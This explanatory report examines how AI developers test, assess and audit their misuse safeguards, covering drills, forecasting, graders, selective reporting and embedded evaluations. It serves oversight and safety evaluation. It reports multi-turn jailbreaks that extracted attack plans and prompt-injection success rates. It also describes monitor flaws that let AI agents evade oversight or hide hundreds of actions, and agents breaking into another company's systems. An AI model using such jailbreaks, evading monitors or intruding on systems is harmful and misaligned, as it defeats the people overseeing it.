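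These answers are more than a year old, and companies may have improved since. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered a new survey, while xAI and three other companies did not. The reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". They considered evidence up to 3 June, nine days before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, so the index can't reflect anything companies learned from that episode.

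Survey answers are also limited because the companies are describing themselves. "Successfully tested" could mean a rehearsal across every product or one engineer reverting one model. A developer could make the claim checkable without revealing anything useful to attackers by publishing the date and form of each drill, the target and actual times, and the number of faults still open.

### Drills between organisations

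Some steps in a response involve other organisations, and a company can't rehearse those properly on its own. CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in 2024. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts from government and industry met for the exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia to look for ways to share information and assess how participants would respond.

The exercise covered cybersecurity incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or connected systems, and that disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. A safeguard bypass that produces dangerous biology answers may not fit that description, because the model can help someone plan a poisoning with no data stolen and no service interrupted, and the harm happens outside the system. Government guidance may soon cover such cases. MeriTalk reports that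 NIST is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction in its updated guide to incident response. NIST also plans a group for people who manage AI incidents, which could hold tabletop exercises.

Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on prevention and neglect coordination after it fails. He attributes this to incentives, because the company that invests in a shared response bears the cost while everyone benefits. He proposes that organisations tell each other in advance what they will do in given circumstances and how they will decide. A joint tabletop exercise would be an inexpensive way to start. Three developers could discuss a jailbreak that works on all their models, and might discover that one would publish a warning while the other two were still working on a fix.

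A jailbreak found at one company may well work at another. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that it could spread to similar systems before any single company can review it and respond. He proposes a government clearinghouse that would send reports to expert groups with responses agreed beforehand, and he would test the scheme with exercises between attacking and defending teams. His proposal covers models that companies use internally, but the problem is at least as serious for public models, which far more people can attack.

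### Whether drills improve real responses

Hospitals, emergency services and security teams have held exercises for decades, but the evidence that exercises improve real responses is weaker than this long history might suggest. In both health emergencies and cybersecurity, most evaluations measure how confident or knowledgeable participants feel, usually with a questionnaire right after the exercise or one before and one after. Participants may feel more confident because they have learned their roles or because the scenario was easy. If planners choose a simple fake bypass and a team contains it in 20 minutes, the team will feel ready, but it could respond worse to a real bypass if it has stopped worrying.

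In O'Reilly's chapter, Google staff who have a great deal of experience with large systems report tangible benefits from regular exercises. But a company that invests in drills usually invests in monitoring, staffing and better software too, so experience alone isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference.

Comparing organisations in a real emergency would be more informative than a questionnaire. Researchers could check whether hospitals that had rehearsed a mass-casualty plan treated patients sooner than those that hadn't. But well-run hospitals probably rehearse more often, and would have done better anyway.

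Developers can test whether tabletop exercises help by randomly choosing which teams take part. Suppose a large developer with 20 on-call teams picks ten this way, then gives all 20 the same unannounced test three months later. Eight of the ten trained teams meet the containment deadline, as do five of the other ten. If the exercise had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 35% of the time. The developer would need more teams or repeated tests to draw a conclusion, and it would still be measuring performance in a test rather than in a real attack. Serious bypasses are too rare for any one company to run the same experiment on real attacks.

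The case for drills is stronger when the aim is to find faults rather than train people. If a drill shows that the commander can't switch off a feature, or that nobody reads the reporting address at weekends, the developer doesn't need a questionnaire or control group to confirm the fault. The benefit depends on whether the developer fixes it.

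## Biases in a developer's assessment of its own safeguards

The people who rate and attack a developer's safeguards and plan its drills usually work for the developer, which wants to release the model. Their assessment can be wrong in three ways. They may make an error of judgement, by overestimating the safeguards or failing to imagine how someone could get past them. They may make an error of incentive, by leaning towards a favourable answer because a launch date or a bonus depends on it. Or they may make an error of measurement, because a faulty test can give the wrong result even to careful staff with nothing to gain.

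| Source of error | In a tier rating | In a red-team test | In a drill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | Assessors give detection full marks because they can't think of any misuse it would miss | The team tries only the kinds of attack it already knows | Planners write a scenario that staff know how to handle |
| Incentive | The manager responsible for a practice picks the evidence for it | A product manager ends the exercise on launch day | The head of incident response writes the report on her own team |
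| Measurement | The evidence covers the main app and leaves out contractors' access | An automatic grader mistakes harmful answers for refusals | The clock starts at the first alert instead of the attacker's first success |

Fixing one kind of error may do little about the others. For example, a more accurate grader won't change the outcome if a manager can ignore its results.

### Doctors and students who rated themselves

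There is little direct evidence on how accurately AI developers judge their own safeguards, partly because nobody knows how strong those safeguards really are. Researchers know more about how accurately doctors judge their own skill, which an examiner can test.

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam or an audit of patient records. The studies contained 20 comparisons. In 13 of these, the self-ratings had little, no or an inverse relationship with the outside measure, and in the other seven the relationship was positive. In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, then explained them to an interviewer who didn't know their ratings. Their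 explanations rarely matched the self-ratings and never exceeded them.

The count of 13 to 7 is only a rough guide. Many of the studies were small, and in most of them the outside assessors may have known the self-ratings. Davis and colleagues didn't pool the results because the studies measured such different skills. A weak relationship also doesn't prove overconfidence, since doctors who rated themselves at random would show one too. A later review, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, is more favourable and concludes that self-assessment can be reasonably accurate but has systematic errors that call for outside feedback.

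Several studies in the 2006 review found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately. Kruger and Dunning (1999) made a similar pattern famous in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how they compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes.

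Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse than others at judging themselves. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, those in the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points, while those in the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5. Luck adds to the effect, because some of the lowest scorers did worse than they usually would. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) used statistical methods meant to avoid these problems to compare 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence with their test results. They found little sign that less able people had worse insight into their ability. In Kruger and Dunning's favour, one of their experiments gave some students a short lesson in logic, and the weakest of them then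 judged their earlier answers more accurately.

This dispute is about the cause of the gap. If every AI developer calls its safeguards strong, the developer with the weakest safeguards overrates them most, whether or not it is worse than the others at judging them. But none of these studies gives a figure for how much to discount a developer's self-rating. The doctors and students were mostly judging their own abilities from general impressions, whereas a developer can run tests and have colleagues criticise the results. However, a developer may never hear about the misuse it missed, so experience does less to correct its confidence.

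### Checking confidence with recorded forecasts

A developer can find out whether its staff are overconfident by recording their forecasts before each red-team exercise and scoring them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

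Suppose a developer runs five exercises, each on a new version of its safeguards. Before each exercise, the engineers who built the safeguards and staff from an unrelated team both estimate the chance that attackers will find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours.

| Exercise | Builders' forecast | Other staff's forecast | Jailbreak found? | Builders' squared error | Other staff's squared error |
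| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 5% | 30% | No | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Average | 11% | 42% | 2 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The builders would have scored better by saying 50% every time. They beat the other staff in the three exercises where nobody found a jailbreak, but lost by a much larger margin in the other two, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the builders estimate a 10% chance of a jailbreak before the sixth exercise, an executive should probably plan for a higher chance.

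The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by reporting 10%. That small difference may not matter to an engineer whose honest forecast could delay a launch, so keeping individual forecasts sealed until the exercise is over would help.

Five exercises are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the builders' probabilities had been exactly right, attackers would have had a 9% chance of succeeding at least twice. The developer could learn faster by asking for forecasts of smaller events, such as whether each of 40 old attacks will work on the new version. But it can only score forecasts against outcomes it observes. If the red team is poor, it finds few jailbreaks, and overconfident builders get excellent scores. The developer also can't score forecasts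 about misuse that goes unnoticed.

### Planting faults to test the testers

Forecasts don't help much with unfamiliar attacks, because people can't assign a sensible probability to an attack they haven't thought of. A developer can at least check how thoroughly its red team searches. To do this, someone outside the team secretly weakens a test copy of the safeguards in several places, and the developer counts how many of these faults the team finds.

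Suppose the red team finds six of ten planted faults, along with nine real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 60% of the real faults, so there were about 15 in total and about six remain. If real faults are only half as easy to find, the team has found about 30% of them, so there were about 30 in total and about 21 remain.

The result depends heavily on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, and no one can plant a weakness that nobody has thought of. Planted faults are therefore better at exposing a poor red team than at certifying a good one. A team that finds only two of ten planted faults will probably miss unknown weaknesses too, but a team that finds all ten may still miss them. A similar test, with the same limits, could be used for tier ratings by giving an assessor a few false or outdated records among the genuine ones to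 see whether she checks them.

### Deadlines and defence contractors

Developers usually test their models shortly before they want to sell them. McCaslin and colleagues, who propose the STREAM reporting standard, note that companies produce model reports on aggressive commercial schedules. In-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

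Deadline pressure can bias a developer's assessment of its safeguards even when no one lies. A red team may get two weeks instead of four, a manager may accept a borderline answer as harmless, or the team may postpone a retest until after launch. Each decision may be defensible, but all three make the safeguards look better. Companies have also deceived people deliberately. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are a reason to take seriously the incentive to make safeguards look good, but they aren't evidence that AI developers deceive people.

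US defence contractors are a closer comparison than doctors, because they are organisations that score their own security and report the score to the government, whose contracts they need. They rate themselves against 110 NIST cybersecurity controls. A perfect score is 110, and a contractor with many gaps can score well below zero.

The best test of these scores would compare them with government assessments for a random sample of contractors. The public evidence is weaker. DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), a blog post from a compliance company, describes MORSE Corp, which claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was minus 142. MORSE paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A self-score can therefore be off by 246 points, but a case that ended in a legal settlement is unlikely to be typical.

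A survey of 302 contractors is broader but measures confidence instead of accuracy. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the average self-score rose from 33 to 51 in a year. Over the same period, the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, after standing at 94% in 2024. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), the survey was commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits if contractors doubt themselves.

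Contractors may have knowingly inflated their scores, and they may also have studied the rules more closely and realised how hard the rules are to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* explains that the government had been about to introduce independent assessments, which would have given contractors a reason to look again. The government paused the programme in July 2026 to consider the burden on small businesses. The average score of 51 out of 110 at least suggests that many contractors admit to large gaps.

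The government doesn't fully trust these scores either. The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* lists three types of assessment, with self-assessment as the "basic" one, and ties confidence in a result to the depth of the assessment. However, an older report, Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*, says the department's inspector general found that the department often failed to verify whether contractors met the requirements.

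AI developers have much the same incentive, since they also gain from a good verdict on their own work, but the size of the error may differ. A contractor works from a fixed list of controls, so an assessor can show that a score is wrong, and a false score can lead to a large fine. A developer that calls its safeguards "sufficient" has often not made a claim precise enough for an assessor to disprove, which makes it easier to exaggerate without getting caught.

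### Thresholds and reporting lines

A developer's simplest protection against deadline pressure is to set the pass mark before testing starts. It should also set a minimum number of testing hours and specify who can grant an exception, because otherwise a manager can keep the pass mark and shorten the test. The evidence required for each tier and the target times for a drill should be set in advance too.

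A pass threshold only limits bias if it is demanding. A developer that expects its red team to succeed after 50 hours can require its safeguards to hold for only 30 and pass comfortably. It can also change the threshold later, sometimes for good reasons, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their frameworks. A dated public record of each version would at least let readers see what changed and when.

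Staff also grade their own work when the people who built a safeguard decide whether an attack on it counts. Suppose that two days before launch, a red team finds a jailbreak that works on half of the test questions. If the red team's leader reports to the head of the product, the product head can call the result borderline and launch on time. That is harder if the leader reports to a board committee, which receives the full results before the product team can edit them. Ideally, the leader's pay also wouldn't depend on the launch date.

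A red team with a separate reporting line still depends on the company. Its members may own shares, and they need the product team's help to get accounts, documents and working test systems. A product team can therefore weaken a test by responding slowly, without tampering with the results. Under the STREAM standard, developers should state how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment and describe any notable disagreements over what the results meant. These disclosures would make such pressure more visible.

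### Refusal rates and single questions

Even a developer with honest staff and no deadline can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) pointed out that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a broader review by 29 experts, examined 445 AI benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses that undermine the claims people base on those benchmarks.

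In its paper, Anthropic criticises the common shortcut of counting refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test while failing someone who needs help. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends checking whether a model helps with the legitimate part of a request and withholds the operational details that could enable harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also wants developers to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests.

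There is good evidence for measuring refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. A high refusal rate may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts harmful and harmless requests together.

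The other shortcut is to send a single question and grade the reply. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends using one AI model to play the user, so that the conversation can develop, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Grading only the first reply would have given full marks to all four consumer chatbots in a recent test by the US Government Accountability Office. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that all four refused at first, but that investigators obtained an attack plan from each in under 12 hours.

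*How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, by Petersen, describes a framework from the Swiss university EPFL that tested AI agents on 176 harmful scenarios. Attacks spread over several exchanges got some models to complete about twice as many harmful tasks as single-question tests did, though the size of the effect varies between models. Longer tests will also make safeguards look strong if the simulated user gives up easily.

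An imperfect test can still be useful for comparing versions. In work on whether models follow their instructions, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests overstated how often those models ignored warnings, but models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. It is unclear whether this holds for misuse, where a person is looking for whatever the test left out.

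### Tests that the safeguards have already seen

Anthropic's paper also warns of contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and the model recognises them. The usual correction, for classifiers as well as models, is to have someone who doesn't train them keep a secret test set.

That protection weakens with repeated use, even if the test questions stay secret. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of a classifier, each of which truly blocks 95% of harmful requests, and test them all on the same 400 secret requests. By chance, the best version will typically score about 97%. If the developer uses these scores to choose that version and then reports its score, it overstates the classifier's true block rate by about two percentage points.

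A developer that uses a set of test questions to choose between versions of a safeguard can avoid biasing its assessment by testing the chosen version once on a second set that nobody has used. Experts then have to keep writing new questions, and they may gradually run out of ideas that differ from the old ones. Drills have the same problem because they also need new scenarios.

### Faulty graders

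Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. According to Business Standard's account of Anthropic's paper, these graders may overlook harmful information, or favour longer answers or models from their own company. A grader may also pass an answer because it includes a warning, even though the harmful information is still there.

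Developers are more likely to notice a grading error that makes their safeguards look worse than one that makes them look better. If a test shows that 30% of attacks succeeded, engineers will read the successful answers and discover any mistake, but if it shows that none succeeded, they may move on without checking. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists ten defects in its own testing software. Six made models look safer than they were, only one made attacks look more successful, and the other three affected a separate measurement. In one of the six, the grader counted a reply as a refusal when the model had merely repeated the disguised request.

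Planting a known fault is a good way to check this kind of test too. The developer can run the whole test on a model with its safeguards switched off, and mix in some answers that experts already know to be harmful. If the test still reports almost no successful attacks, either the attacks or the grader must be poor. The check is quick, but it catches only large failures, because a grader that recognises obvious harm may still miss a subtle answer that would help an expert.

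For a more precise estimate, experts can grade a random sample of answers without knowing which system wrote them or how the automatic grader scored them. Suppose the grader records 20 successes in 1,000 attacks, and experts reread 200 of the 980 apparent failures and find two that were successes. If that sample is typical, about ten of the 980 were successes, so the true total is about 30.

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one extra success to 35, and the developer would have to pay experts to read many more answers to narrow it. Blinding may also fail if experts recognise a company's style of refusal, and experts can disagree about whether an answer would help an attacker. Even so, blind grading removes the temptation to judge a borderline answer generously because a colleague's launch depends on it.

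### Choosing which results to report

A developer can get a false pass by repeating a test, even if it runs each test honestly. Suppose the test allows at most two of 100 attacks to succeed, and the true success rate is 4%. The safeguards have about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes ineffective changes after each failure and retests, for up to four tests in all, the chance of at least one pass is about 65%. Someone who sees only the final report will think that the changes worked.

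A developer can correct for selective reruns by setting the number of tests beforehand and publishing every run. Some reruns are legitimate, such as those after a test crashes or the developer makes a real repair. An independent employee could keep the log and decide which reruns count, although outsiders would still have to trust that the log was complete.

Published reports don't contain enough detail to rule out this kind of selection. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately. All three authors then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object.

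Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. Reports met fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude Opus 4 report's highest count was 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report's was 5 of 19. No report specified concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions about the model's capabilities, so readers couldn't tell whether a worse score would have changed those conclusions.

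In one example from the comparison, the choice of test changed how much a newer model appeared to have improved. On a virology test where the model had to pick one correct answer, o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden progress in a dangerous skill. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio's recommendation came out, so it may not have chosen the easier version deliberately.

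The comparison covers tests of what models can do and leaves out red-teaming, so it is only indirect evidence about safeguard reports. Reed and colleagues picked companies with unusually detailed reports, and they had helped write the standard they applied. The missing details prevent outsiders from checking the tests for bias, but they don't prove that any test was biased.

Developers can also select results by leaving out the versions of a product that perform badly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against testing a model for dangerous capabilities only while its safeguards are on, because it may then look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. The choice of settings can also affect results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks over several exchanges succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's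 Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and 43.5% with it on. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would report about half the success rate that attackers achieve with it off. According to Help Net Security, Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that showed this kind of variation.

To prevent this, the developer can list every product, setting and group of users before testing, and have someone outside the product team choose which ones to test. It should report the worst result separately, because an average can hide it, as with tier scores. The list may still miss a route everyone has forgotten, like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations. Comparing the list with the company's server logs would catch some of these omissions, since the logs record requests to the model even through routes that nobody remembered to test.

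## Outside checks on a developer's assessment

How much an outside check can establish depends largely on the access the developer grants. For example, an outsider who has only the published report can't search the developer's server logs for routes to the model that nobody remembered to test.

### What each level of access shows

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
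| Published documents | Whether the developer has named a requirement, a test and a person in charge | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| The public product | How much work it takes to get past the safeguards from an ordinary account | Unreleased versions, routes for special customers, and whether anyone noticed the attack |
| Special model access | How the safeguards perform before release, and how capable the model is without them | How staff respond to real bypasses |
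| Logs and staff | When past bypasses started and ended, and which traffic skipped the classifiers | Records that the developer didn't hand over |
| A place inside the company | Whether the records match daily practice, and problems nobody outside knew to ask about | Whatever the contract rules out |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe special access by what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three levels:

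- **AL1:** Testers send requests and read the answers (black-box access), with minimal information. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** Testers also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words (grey-box access), and get substantial information. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- **AL3:** Testers have full access to the internals and can train the model further (white-box access), with comprehensive information. This might suit a release decision that depends on their results.

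The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The three levels are an attempt to define it.

The access levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities and fit safeguard tests less well. Someone attacking a hosted model has only black-box access, so a black-box test of the safeguards is realistic. Information about the classifiers mostly saves testers time. To judge recovery, testers need incident records that show, for example, how long the last bypass went unrepaired. The paper's examples of useful information don't include such records, so even a tester with AL3 access might not have them.

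Testing time matters at every level. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest periods in the taxonomy exceed 20 working days. Suppose a jailbreak takes one expert 100 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The expert has a 33% chance of finding it in a 40-hour week and an 80% chance in 160 hours. Finding nothing in the first week is therefore only weak evidence that no jailbreak exists.

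A tester may also need time to understand what a finding means. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. The attack hijacked another person's agent, so it wasn't a test of misuse safeguards, but a safeguard tester who stopped early could also dismiss a flaw that attackers can exploit.

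### Ratings made from documents

Published documents are the easiest thing to check because nobody needs the developer's permission. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two more researchers reviewed all the scores. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than vague ones ("we may consider").

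The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from among the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall wasn't due to unsolved science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses more kinds of evidence than SaferAI's rating, including test results, news reports and a company survey. Seven experts graded the companies across six domains, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Five companies appear in both ratings. SaferAI's score includes safeguards under "risk treatment".

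| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: risk treatment | Index: safety framework | Index: overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D | F |

The two ratings have the same top two companies and the same bottom one, but they aren't independent. The index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-framework grades, and its own experts did only the scoring. The order of the middle two companies depends on the method. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a rating site that also counts what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

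Both ratings are ageing. SaferAI updated its ratings website in July, but its score is for the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June, and in early December its list of recent projects included the summer edition but no later one.

### Why a good document is weak evidence

A rater who works from documents can give credit for a promise that the developer doesn't keep. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. Like maturity tiers based on practices, the criteria also measure whether a process exists, not whether it works. A rater can also underrate a developer with strong safeguards, since it may publish little about them. Without an independent audit, a reader can't tell whether a rating overstates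 or understates a developer's safeguards.

Readers can at least notice what a document leaves out. The 2025 essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* pointed out that Google DeepMind's report on a model with possibly dangerous biology skills contained almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI claimed to have "filters" without explaining what they were. The essay also judged that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether the companies always used them. Anthropic's later disclosure about its contractors' unfiltered conversations showed that this was a reasonable concern.

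An outsider can partly check a developer's document by attacking the model it covers. The essay tested xAI's model this way, and the model didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. In July 2026, FAR.AI's much larger search broke the safeguards on models from Google and xAI but not on the tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This result fits SaferAI's ranking, but four companies are too few to show that developers with better documents tend to have better safeguards.

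The security company Gray Swan added another public test in December 2026, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, most of them about how AI agents behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Such tests show what ordinary customers can get out of a model, but they usually come after release and do not show whether the developer noticed the attack.

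### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should see as much as an employee doing similar work.

The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify agents' traffic, making it much less likely to monitor that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

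METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes, which is the last step of recovery by the standard used in the earlier sections.

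Both pilots examined AI agents that the companies run internally, so they provide little evidence of how well the companies stop users from misusing a model. They are still relevant because the same kind of fault can affect misuse safeguards. If some requests reach the model by a route that skips a classifier, the classifier can't block them, and an attacker working through the public product may never find that route.

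An on-site assessment may not be thorough. METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. They had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

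Their assignments differ a great deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

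Apollo has less access to OpenAI than an employee would. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics raised similar points. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

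The publication terms are better than in the summer pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under Apollo's new terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which seems right.

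For misuse, the scope of OpenAI's first assessments is a bigger limitation than the assessors' access. OpenAI says the assessments focus on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assignments covers a customer seeking help with a weapon.

Evaluators embedded at a developer could learn things about its misuse safeguards that they couldn't learn by attacking from outside. They could search the logs for the first and last successful use of each of the last ten known bypasses, to calculate each exposure window independently of the developer. They could also run an unannounced drill and check whether a patch reached every product. Much of this would take weeks rather than months and wouldn't require access to the model's weights.

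### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outsiders can be biased too, especially if the company they are judging chooses them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent teams. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

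The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants pick them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

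The researchers changed the selection, the pay and the rechecking together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors because they have public reputations as critics of AI risk, and some may accept no fee. But a developer can influence evaluators without paying them, because they need its invitation. If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the developer can invite someone else next time.

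A version for AI might have developers pay into a common fund. An independent body would assign evaluators and use the fund to pay them, along with a second team that would repeat some of the tests. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure the same chimney again. A second red team may fail to find a jailbreak because of bad luck or because the developer has since changed the classifiers. The second team could more easily check whether reported jailbreaks work and whether the first team graded the model's answers fairly.

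Other ties are easier to disclose than to avoid in a field this small:

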